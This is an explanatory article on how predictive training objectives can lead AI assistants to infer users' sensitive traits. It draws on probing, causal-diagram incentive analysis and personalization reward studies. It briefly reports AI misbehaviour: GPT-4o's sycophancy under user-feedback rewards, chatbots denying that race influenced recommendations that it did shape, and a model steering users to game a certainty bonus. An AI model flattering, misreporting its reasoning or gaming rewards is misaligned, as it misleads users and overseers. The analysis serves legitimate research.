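# Predictive optimization as an incentive for AI systems to infer sensitive personal traits

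## What it means for an assistant to infer a sensitive trait

Predictive optimization, in the broad sense, means building a system to predict as accurately as possible. Facts about a person help predict what that person will say, choose or approve of, so an AI assistant trained to make such predictions may come to infer a user's sex, ethnicity, health, religion or income even though nobody asked it to. These are sensitive traits, meaning personal characteristics whose disclosure or use can harm someone. A sensitive trait is also a protected attribute where the law restricts discrimination based on it.

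A user might write, "Can you recommend a novel for a long train ride? It's my birthday treat," and add a birthday-cake emoji. The user hasn't mentioned gender, but the emoji gives a little information about it. *Through a Gender Lens* (Chen, Lu et al., 2017) analysed 401 million messages from 134,419 users of an Android keyboard who had reported their gender. Women put an emoji in 7.96% of their messages and men in 7.02%, so the presence of one should move a guess from even odds to about 53% female. The choice of emoji revealed more. Women made up between 69% and 87% of the users of each of the ten most informative emojis, including the birthday cake, compared with 53% of the whole sample. A classifier that used a person's whole emoji history got their gender right 81.1% of the time.

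An emoji that suggests gender is a proxy, meaning a separate feature that is statistically associated with the sensitive trait. Names, postcodes and hobbies are other common proxies.

*Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) describes Grundy, an early recommender system that sorted its users into stereotypes and offered them novels that people had classified by hand to fit. Grundy's designer wrote the stereotypes and could look them up, but a language model contains no such list, so researchers have to establish indirectly whether it has made a guess about the user.

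### How an assistant learns

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. People of different ages, places and incomes write differently, so any hint about the author in the earlier text can improve the prediction of the later text.

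OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages that follow for ChatGPT. Developers first tune the model on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, and judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

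That episode concerned flattery, not sensitive traits, but it shows one way users' approval enters training. A predictive reward is any training signal that rises when the model better predicts the user's words, preferences, profile or feedback. Thumbs-up data can act as one because answers that suit the person rating them tend to get more approval.

### Four levels of inference

Claims that an assistant "knows" a user's gender run together four different states of affairs.

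| Level | In the book request | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The wording and the emoji carry information about the user's gender | On labelled messages, some predictor, even a simple word count, beats the base rate |
| Encoded | The model's internal state differs with the user's presumed gender | A classifier reads presumed gender from that state better than surface wording alone allows |
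| Used | The presumed gender changes which novel the assistant names | The recommendation changes when an experimenter alters that part of the internal state |
| Stated | The assistant writes "as a woman, you might enjoy…", or names a gender when asked | The text of the answer |

A model's internal state consists of activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, each token has 5,120 activations at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the user's presumed gender, from those numbers. It usually takes a weighted sum of them and converts the result into a probability. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without careful controls. An assistant's user model is the information about the current user held in its activations, its memory or a written profile. A latent inference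 is a guess in the user model, whether or not the assistant states it or acts on it.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B using synthetic conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The best probes were 94% accurate on gender and 96 to 98% accurate on the other three traits. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier that used only counts of words and letter sequences, without a language model. It reached 92% on gender and 96 to 98% on the rest. The probes' accuracies therefore show mainly that the traits could be recovered from the text. They don't establish whether the model had formed its own representation of them, and Garg notes that they don't rule this out.

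A latent inference can also be wrong, whereas a trait is recoverable only if it can be predicted correctly. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built conversations from templates in which a user mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. All three models they tested shifted their internal representation of the user toward the stereotyped group. For some groups, this happened even after the user had explicitly claimed a different identity. For example, a model could represent a man who likes clothing design as female.

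*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of encoded information that never changes the output, and it carries over to the book request. Let Z be the presumed gender, coded 0 or 1, and let the model's final internal state equal Z, so that a probe would read it perfectly. The model scores two novels, giving the first 0 and the second Z − 2. The second novel's score is then −2 or −1, so the assistant always names the first.

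The result depends on the assistant always choosing the novel with the highest score. If it instead samples each novel with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, it chooses the second novel 12% of the time for one gender and 27% for the other. Whether a model uses a trait can therefore depend on a setting outside its weights.

Evidence that a model uses a trait it has inferred has to come from an intervention. One such intervention is steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the model's activations during generation to see how the output changes. When Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they steered it to represent the user's socioeconomic status as low, it said that no direct flights existed. This is strong evidence that the model can act on such a direction. But the experimenters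 chose the strength of the steering, and a faint signal from a cake emoji may not change the output.

Matched pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one cue, come closer to the ordinary case because a consistent difference in output can be traced to that cue. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared film recommendations after conversations with and without cultural cues. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models in the study, while cues associated with White users shifted none. The size of the internal change correlated with the size of the shift, with correlations up to 0.87. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first inferred an identity. A conversation about Kwanzaa, for example, has a demographic association, but its topic alone might change which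 films a model recommends.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked three models high-stakes questions after real conversations with people who had reported their own demographics. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342, and the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographics did.

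*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from implicit cues and tailoring the response to that inference. Matched pairs cannot show whether the assistant made such an inference. It is safer to use the term only for the observable effect, a change in an assistant's answers caused by cues to an identity the user never stated.

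In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, sometimes implying the user's race through dialect or a cultural reference. They then asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. When race had only been implied, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time. Yet for non-White users, the recommendations leaned toward the user's own group even when the model denied any influence. These denials are not necessarily concealment, but because language models describe the causes of their own output unreliably, asking an assistant whether it used a trait is a poor test of whether it did.

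The opposite error, which is just as easy to make, is to assume that a model had already inferred a trait because it can guess the trait when asked. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) instructed 18 models to guess the demographics of people who wrote neutral questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" In the paper's example, a model guessed that the person asking this was female, White, urban, well-off and highly educated. Across all the questions, though, most models guessed male far more often than female. The researchers had filtered out questions with explicit demographic markers, so the guesses drew mostly on population averages and stereotypes.

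### Capability, tendency and incentive

A model has the capability to infer a trait if it can do so when asked, and the tendency if it does so unasked. Training creates an incentive if it rewards the inference. Much of the public evidence concerns capability. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reported that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles, and that their top guess was correct up to 85% of the time.

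How well a model infers a sensitive trait depends on the trait and the evidence available. Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study gave the larger model Kimi K2.6 single conversations and asked it to infer seven traits. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. The researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning to save computation, so the result may understate its ability. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also found that results depended on the cue. When asked for the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when they had stated it, 9.7% of the time from dialect, and less than 2% of the time from conversational context.

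An assistant's refusal to infer a sensitive trait is weak evidence that it can't. In an audit by Panda and colleagues, GPT-4.1 filled in nearly every attribute, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. They attribute the difference more to alignment and training choices than to scale.

A model's tendency to infer a trait is harder to measure, because the measurement can prompt the inference. Chen and colleagues got their most accurate readings after appending "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation, which in effect asks the model for the user's gender. The 2025 study of stereotypes used the same method. Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's message with nothing appended, which is closer to the unprompted case. These probes were 91% accurate on gender, slightly below the 92% that Garg got from wording alone.

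An incentive to infer a sensitive trait is a property of the training set-up, and a model may not have responded to it yet. Suppose that half of users are women and half are men. Each gender has a favourite novel, which 70% of that gender and 40% of the other give a thumbs-up. An assistant that recommends the same novel to everyone gets approval 55% of the time. If it instead guesses each user's gender and recommends that gender's favourite, its approval rate depends on how often it guesses correctly. When its only evidence is that a user used an emoji, and it guesses correctly 53% of the time, it gets approval from about 56% of those users. When it guesses correctly 81% of the time, it gets 64%. The incentive to infer gender grows with the evidence available about each user, and it disappears if both groups like the same books. Formal criteria make this comparison exact for a given training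 objective. A model can also tend to infer a trait without any current incentive, if the tendency is left over from pre-training and later tuning neither rewards nor removes it.

### Where "predictive optimization" comes from

The term "predictive optimization" originally had a narrower meaning. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined it in *Against Predictive Optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition covers a college that ranks applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that applies a fixed test-score threshold. It also excludes a college that trains a model to imitate its past admissions officers, because that model doesn't predict future outcomes.

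Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications and examined eight of them in detail. They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision: higher bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The measurable target often differs from the real goal, as when Optum's ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs.
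- Training data rarely match the place of use.
- Social outcomes resist prediction in any case.
- Performance differs between demographic groups, and statistical corrections can leave long-standing inequality in place.
- People often cannot contest the result. A Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many on the basis of incorrect data.
- People adapt their behaviour to the score.

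Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should carry the burden of showing otherwise.

A book recommendation falls outside that definition because nobody is deciding the user's bail, loan or job. In its wider use, the phrase covers any system optimized to predict its users. Such a system is usually trained to predict something other than a sensitive trait, but it may learn to infer the trait in the process. The objections to predictive optimization apply to these systems to different degrees. Thumbs-up data differ from a user's real interests much as healthcare costs differ from healthcare needs, and users can hardly contest a guess they never see. The objection about limits to prediction is much weaker here, because an assistant predicts the next word or rating rather than an arrest within two years. Better accuracy would not resolve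 the concerns, since a correct guess about someone's health or religion can do more harm than a wrong one.

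## Checking whether a training objective rewards the inference

If a model predicts words or preferences, we can use basic probability to work out how much its training objective rewards it for guessing a user's trait. A small example shows how.

### How much a cue is worth

Let x be a cue in the user's message, a the user's trait, and y the outcome that the model has to predict, such as whether this user wants a historical novel. Suppose the cue carries information about the outcome only because it carries information about the trait. The best possible prediction is then:

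P(y|x) = Σₐ P(a|x) P(y|a)

For each value of the trait, the formula multiplies the probability that the user has it, given the cue, by the probability of the outcome among people who have it, then adds the products. The first probability, P(a|x), is a guess about the trait. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for text in general, with a hidden concept behind the words in place of the trait.

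Suppose groups A and B are the same size. The cue appears in the messages of 80% of group A and 20% of group B. In group A, 70% of people want a historical novel, compared with 30% in group B. A model with no information about the user should predict a 0.50 chance that the user wants one. If the cue appears, the chance that the user is in group A is 0.8, so the model should predict 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the cue is missing, the best prediction is 0.38.

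Pre-training scores such predictions by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that ignores the cue has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Using the cue lowers this to 0.664, and knowing the trait itself would lower it to 0.611. The cue therefore provides about a third of the reduction in loss that knowing the trait would.

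Weak cues reduce the loss far less, because the reduction grows roughly with the square of the shift in the prediction. The presence of an emoji, for example, supports only a 53% guess about gender. A cue that weak would move the prediction here from 0.50 to 0.512 and reduce the loss by 0.0003 nats, about a hundredth of the reduction from the stronger cue.

If the user writes "I want a historical novel", the outcome is already known and the trait adds nothing to the prediction. If the user makes a vaguer remark, such as "I sometimes read history", the trait could still improve the prediction somewhat.

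The assumption that the cue works only through the trait rarely holds exactly. For example, a question about pruning roses predicts an interest in gardening books whatever the user's age. In such cases P(y|a) becomes P(y|a,x), and some or all of the gain comes from the topic itself. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that conversation topics predicted salary advice much better than demographics did, which is a reason not to credit every gain to a guess about the person.

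The reward for inferring a trait also depends on the system's exact task. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 90% of group A and 60% of group B like one novel, while half of each group likes another. An assistant that earns a thumbs-up for a good recommendation should offer everyone the more popular novel, so guessing the group doesn't help. If it instead has to predict whether each of the same users will like that novel, knowing the group cuts the expected loss from 0.562 to 0.499 nats.

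### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Real systems have many inputs, and the numbers are often unknown, but a causal influence diagram allows a partial check without those numbers. It is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One node stands for the system's decision, one or more stand for its utility (the quantity it maximizes), and the others stand for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system receives that fact before making the decision.

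In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say that a system has an observation incentive for a fact if seeing it before the decision would raise the highest expected utility the system could reach. Decision theorists say that such a fact has positive value of information.

The graph shows where an observation incentive is possible. The analyst looks for an open path between the fact and a utility node that the decision can affect, treating the decision and everything else the system sees as known:

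- A known node closes a path that runs through it as a link in a chain or as a common cause.
- A node where two arrows meet, a common effect, works the other way round: the path is closed until that node or one of its effects is known. For example, burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. They are unrelated in general, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

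If a path is open, at least some numbers consistent with the graph produce an observation incentive. If every path is closed, none do.

In the book example, the trait affects both the cue and the preference. The model receives the cue as input, and the score depends on the prediction and the preference. The path from the trait through the preference to the score is open, so an observation incentive for the trait is possible. When the user states the preference, it becomes an observed variable, which closes that path.

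A system can have an observation incentive for something it cannot observe. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. Information about how active the user is would improve its recommendations, but it receives only a step count from a fitness tracker. The incentive may lead the program to infer activity from the steps, much as a model might infer a trait from a cue. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the same step count would give the program no new information.

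Whether a system has an incentive to infer a trait depends on its objective as well as its inputs. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted a higher proportion of men than of women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both use an applicant's choice of department in admissions. One wants strong students and the right number in each department, and has no observation incentive for gender. The other covertly wants to shift the gender balance, so it may use the department to infer gender. Gender affects admission through the same causal route in both, and only the objective differs. An outsider may not know a university's objective, but the developers of a machine learning system know what they are training it to optimize.

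A system can have an observation incentive for something that does not affect its behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot, who has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The paper therefore defines a response incentive in terms of a system's policy, the rule that turns what the system sees into a decision. A system has a response incentive on a trait if, under every optimal policy, changing the trait would change the decision in at least some circumstances.

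To check for a response incentive, the analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot improve the decision. If a chain of arrows still leads from the trait to the decision, a response incentive is possible.

### When the most accurate prediction is unfair

Response incentives matter because they are linked to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if its probabilities would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Checking this involves inferring the person's background circumstances from what is known, then changing the protected attribute and recomputing everything it affects.

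A matched pair is a narrower test than the counterfactual because it changes only one cue. A different upbringing might also have changed the user's vocabulary, interests and question.

One way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only facts that the sensitive attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone therefore overcharges that group. In a simple linear model, including race would correct the error, so withholding a trait can itself introduce unfairness. A language model has few unaffected facts to rely on, since a person's background can influence almost anything they write.

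Carey and colleagues proved that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is no response incentive on that attribute. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the equivalent statement that if there is a response incentive, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. In that case, more training or a more capable model cannot remove the unfairness. To remove it, the developer has to change the objective or the inputs, or accept a lower score.

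In one hypothetical example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school a student attends, the school determines the quality of their education, and education determines their grade. Gender has no effect on grades. Given the high school, adding the applicant's race would not make the prediction more accurate, so race has no value of information. But the best prediction depends on the high school, which depends on race, so there is a response incentive on race and the objective rewards unfairness.

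Hiding the high school reverses both results. A chain of arrows no longer leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But race would now help predict the grade, because it carries information about the hidden school.

The table sets these cases beside the book example.

| What the system predicts, and from what | Would seeing the trait improve the prediction? | Does the best prediction respond to the trait? |
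|---|---|---|
| Grade, from high school and gender (trait: race) | No | Yes |
| Grade, from gender only (trait: race) | Yes | No |
| Book preference, from a cue | Yes | Yes |
| Book preference, from the user's own statement | No | Yes |

In the last row, a user from the other group might have asked for a different book, so the best prediction responds to the trait. But the model can make that prediction from the request alone, and inferring the user's group would not improve it. A response incentive is therefore poor evidence that an objective rewards inferring the trait.

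Carey and colleagues suggest combining the criteria, so that an objective counts as rewarding unfairness only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. They apply this test to a car insurer that sees drivers' addresses and marital status. Race influences where people live, and the address affects how many accidents are recorded, though not how many occur. Under the combined test, the insurer's objective does not count as rewarding unfairness, because knowing race does not improve the prediction once the address is known. That seems right if the concern is whether the objective rewards guessing race. It is harder to accept as a judgment about fairness, since race can still affect what a driver pays.

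These diagrams have practical limits, several of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst has to know what causes what, and a wrong arrow can change the answer. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a trait worth 0.0003 nats looks the same as one worth 0.08. The lack of an incentive on one variable offers little protection if another variable is a proxy for it. The criteria also describe optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal.

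### From an incentive to an internal guess

Even where the objective rewards using a trait, a model need not form a separate estimate of it. In the first book example, the model could learn to output 0.62 when the cue is present and 0.38 when it is absent. Those are the best predictions, and log loss depends only on predictions, so a model that reaches them by estimating the group first gets no lower loss.

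A separate estimate of the trait becomes more useful as the number of cues and outcomes grows. With twenty cues that can each be present or absent, a lookup table would need more than a million entries for each outcome. A model that first combines the cues into one estimate of the trait can reuse it for every outcome. This argument rests on efficiency, and a large network might learn other shortcuts.

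Two studies of transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, give reasons to doubt that networks will form such estimates. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer a pattern from examples and apply it to a new case. They compared standard transformers with versions that had to compress the examples into a short summary before seeing the new case. The summaries usually captured the hidden quantity behind the pattern, but these versions predicted no better than the standard ones. The tasks included regression and visual puzzles, and the training was not next-token prediction, so the result applies only loosely to language models.

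*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token training doesn't force a transformer to keep a running summary of earlier tokens, because it can look back at them whenever it needs to. The paper adds a second objective, in which the model also has to predict its own next internal state, and proves that a model that fully meets both objectives must hold such a summary.

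Experiments with small transformers suggest the opposite. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. In the book example, P(a|x) is a belief state for a trait that never changes.

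For a process with three hidden states, a linear formula could recover the ideal observer's belief state from the network's 64 activations at each token. The match improved during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs. In another process, several belief states gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network still represented these belief states differently. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation (R²) in distances between the network's internal states, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. If the same holds for users, a model might retain a guess about a trait that does not affect the next word because the guess could help predict later ones.

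Shai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that different users in the training data resemble separate components of one large process, so that a model has to work out from context which component it is reading. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Belief states for natural language would not fit in a model's activations without compression, and nobody knows what the compression would discard. The linear form is also not necessary, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves one of the tasks perfectly without it.

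Later experiments come somewhat closer to the situation of a model interacting with real users. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take only 10, and the trained networks ended up using about 10. By analogy, a language model might track a user's age separately from their income. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues used a setting closer to dialogue, training transformers on two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented a separate belief about each agent. Replacing one of these beliefs with one from another sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though this did not work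 for every process they tried.

Results are weaker in more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) had a language model write ordinary text while steering it towards one of eight hidden states, which changed about every 20 tokens. A small model trained on that text tracked the hidden state only partly (R² of 0.49). Its activations identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. By contrast, a user's sex or ethnicity usually stays the same throughout a conversation, so evidence about it has longer to build up.

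In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six full-size open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and inserting a different belief state generally shifted the models' predictions to match. The researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well. Even so, the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle, while a request for a book may contain 20. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models had to learn an unfamiliar process from the letters, whereas pre-training has already exposed a language model to how different people write.

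Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a language model to predict the next token gives it internal representations that are close to a linear function of the log probabilities of the hidden concepts. One condition is that the text nearly determines those concepts, which a long message about someone's pregnancy might do but a birthday-cake emoji would not.

These findings make it plausible that a language model keeps an estimate of a trait when that estimate improves many predictions over a long conversation. They give much less reason to expect a model to form one from a faint cue in a single request. A separate estimate may also be hard to isolate, since *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that the parts of a model's activations carrying different variables can overlap.

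Evidence that a model encodes a trait also does not show that its training objective rewarded inferring that trait. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found that a model trained only to classify faces by gender also learned to recognize race, including races absent from its training data.

### A short procedure

The following check estimates the pressure that a training method creates, not whether a given model has yielded to it.

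1. Name the target. Write down exactly what raises the score, such as the probability given to the next word or a thumbs-up for a recommendation. As the example of the two novels shows, these can differ in whether they reward a guess about the user.
2. Draw the graph. Include the trait, whatever it affects, everything the system sees, its decision and its score. If every path from the trait to the score is closed, the objective gives no reason to infer the trait, provided that the arrows are right.
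3. Ask what the trait adds to what is already known. At this stage, count as known only what the assistant is meant to rely on, such as the request and any stated preferences. Given data from people who have reported the trait, train one predictor with it and one without, and compare their losses on new cases. In the worked example the gap is 0.082 nats.
4. List the cues, including names, dialect, topics, emojis and stored memories, and add them to the predictor that lacks the trait. In the worked example they close 0.029 nats of the gap. Cues should stay out of the previous step because a perfect proxy would make the trait look worthless there, even though the system was using it in full. Finally, check whether the cues still predict the outcome among people who share the same trait. If they do, some of the gain comes from the cues themselves and would remain without any guess about the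 person.

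## Training methods that reward knowledge of the user

Most training rewards knowledge of the user only when it improves some other score. Researchers who want assistants to adapt to individuals have designed rewards to depend on that knowledge. They mostly use simulated users, whose traits and preferences they write in advance, so they can check the model's output against them. Depending on the method, a model earns the reward by improving its guess about the user, writing an accurate profile, giving an answer that suits preferences the user never stated, or getting the user's approval.

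### Rewarding a better guess

Often, it is clear only at the end of a conversation whether an assistant has suited its user, and a single final score gives little indication of which early questions were useful. Large groups also dominate the training data, so a model tends to learn behavior that suits the majority. To address both problems, *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward at every turn for learning about the user.

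Their set-up uses four language models. One is the model in training, a second plays the user, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth is a classifier that reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each type of user. When the probability of the user's true type goes up, the model in training receives a bonus equal to the increase. If one question raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 and the next raises it to 0.9, the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.3.

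The guess about the user therefore comes from the classifier, not the model in training. The bonus rewards conversations from which the user's type can be inferred, so a model could earn it by asking good questions without encoding the type itself. The model needs to encode the type only if the final score depends on how well the conversation suits that user.

In one test, the model taught simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on exercises. A Gemini model compared pairs of conversations. On personalization, the version trained with the accuracy bonus won 75.25% of its comparisons with an ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, but on conversation quality it won only 40.25%. Some of that loss in quality seems avoidable, because when Wan and colleagues based the bonus on the logarithm of the probability, the quality ratings were significantly higher than the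 baseline's.

The other test involved more sensitive traits than a preferred learning style. The model acted as a health adviser to simulated users with 20 attributes, including age and socioeconomic status, and five of the attributes mattered for the choice of exercise strategy. The model could ask questions over several turns before recommending a strategy, and it earned the final reward only if the recommendation suited the user's profile. It succeeded 54% of the time after supervised tuning, 68.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and up to 87.5% with the bonus.

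Wan and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model memorized links between superficial details of the training users and the strategies that suited them, and that these links failed with new users. The models trained with the bonus asked questions that separated one type of user from another. If so, pressure to know the user led the ordinary model to guess from incidental details and the others to ask. A user can see a question about income and decline to answer it, but cannot see a guess. An evaluator has to read the conversations to tell the two habits apart, because success rates don't distinguish them.

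### Why removing the bonus leaves the incentive in place

It would be natural to blame the bonus for any inference the model learns to make. But under certain conditions, a bonus of this kind has no effect on which policy is best. The relevant result concerns potential-based reward shaping, in which the designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state of the conversation. Here the potential Φ is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's true type. Moving from state s to state s′ earns the bonus:

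F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when we add up the bonuses, so the total is the last potential minus the first. In the example above, the total is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a single question that raised the probability to 0.9 would give the same total.

The theorem also requires the potential to return to a fixed value, usually zero, when the conversation ends. That final step subtracts 0.9, so the total bonus becomes −0.5. A conversation that revealed nothing about the user would also total −0.5. Since every policy receives the same total bonus, the bonus can't make one policy better than another. It changes only the timing of the feedback, which can make a good policy easier to find.

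If a developer leaves out the final step, a model that discovers the user's type earns 0.4 in total and one that learns nothing earns zero. The bonus then creates an incentive of its own, so an evaluator should check how the training code handles the last turn. Wan and colleagues also tried rewards without the shaping form and note that the guarantee does not cover them.

Where the theorem applies, the bonus cannot make finding out about the user optimal if it was not already, so the incentive must come from the original reward. In the exercise task, that reward depends on whether the recommendation suits the user, so information about the five relevant attributes was valuable even without the bonus. Removing the bonus might make the model worse at finding out about users, as the gap between 68.5% and 87.5% suggests, but the objective would still favour learning about them.

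### Certainty without accuracy

Another version of the bonus rewards increased certainty, whether or not the classifier is right. It measures the fall in the entropy of the classifier's prediction. Entropy is highest when all types have equal probability and zero when one type has a probability of 1. If the classifier starts at even odds between two types and then assigns 95% probability to the wrong one, entropy falls by 0.49 nats, the same as if it had assigned 95% to the right one. The accuracy bonus would instead impose a penalty of 0.45, because the probability of the true type has dropped from 0.50 to 0.05.

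Models trained with the entropy bonus did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one case, a student had expressed a preference for stories, but the teacher model persisted with a hands-on approach. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "controlling behavior", in which the model steers the conversation so that the classifier assigns the user to a particular type. Tying the bonus to the student's true type resolved the problem.

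The same failure could occur with sensitive traits. An assistant rewarded for certainty about its users might steer them into conversations typical of one group, and the transcripts would seem to confirm its guess that they belong to that group. High confidence in a user model is therefore weak evidence that the inferred trait is correct, or even that it could be inferred from what the user chose to write.

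### Scoring a written profile

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, made the guess itself part of the model's output. At every turn, their model writes a reply and a profile of the user. The profile earns a reward equal to its F1 score, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are correct) with recall (the share of the true entries that it found). If k of the model's m entries match a true profile with n entries, the score is:

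F1 = 2k / (m + n)

Of the profile's ten fields, three (age, gender and marital status) are protected attributes in many jurisdictions. Education, occupation, family background and location can reveal income or serve as proxies for ethnicity. The remaining fields are interests, personality traits and "others", which could contain almost anything. The reward therefore targets sensitive traits directly, although its stated aim is only to make replies more personal.

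The formula also rewards guessing about things the user has not mentioned. If the model adds an entry that has probability p of being correct, the expected score becomes 2(k + p) / (m + n + 1). This is an improvement whenever p is greater than k / (m + n), which is half the current score. Since F1 can't exceed 1, that threshold can't exceed 0.5, so any guess about gender that is more than 50% likely to be correct raises the expected score.

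For example, suppose a user has revealed three of ten facts and the model has recorded all three correctly. Guessing the user's gender at random would raise the model's expected score from 0.46 to 0.50. An emoji that raises the chance of a correct guess to 53% would add only another 0.004. Most of the gain comes from filling in the field at all, so a developer who wants the model to leave unknown fields blank would need a heavier penalty for wrong entries.

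The "true" profiles may also be partly guesswork. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to convert written descriptions of fictional users into the ten fields. They instructed it to supply a plausible value for any field the description didn't cover, and never to write "unknown". A character's marital status might therefore be an assumption GPT-4o-mini made from the character's hobbies. The simulated user then acted out the completed profile, revealing it gradually. Until the user revealed a field, a model could do well on it by making the same assumptions as GPT-4o-mini, whether or not they would hold for real people.

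A second reward depended on the reply. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a user with the given profile would want to keep talking, and a reply received no reward unless it was natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on both rewards. GPT-4o then judged how well the model's replies suited 74 test users over ten turns. The average score rose from 7.97 to 73.38 out of 100. On another set of profiles with unfamiliar fields, it rose from 1.78 to 52.74.

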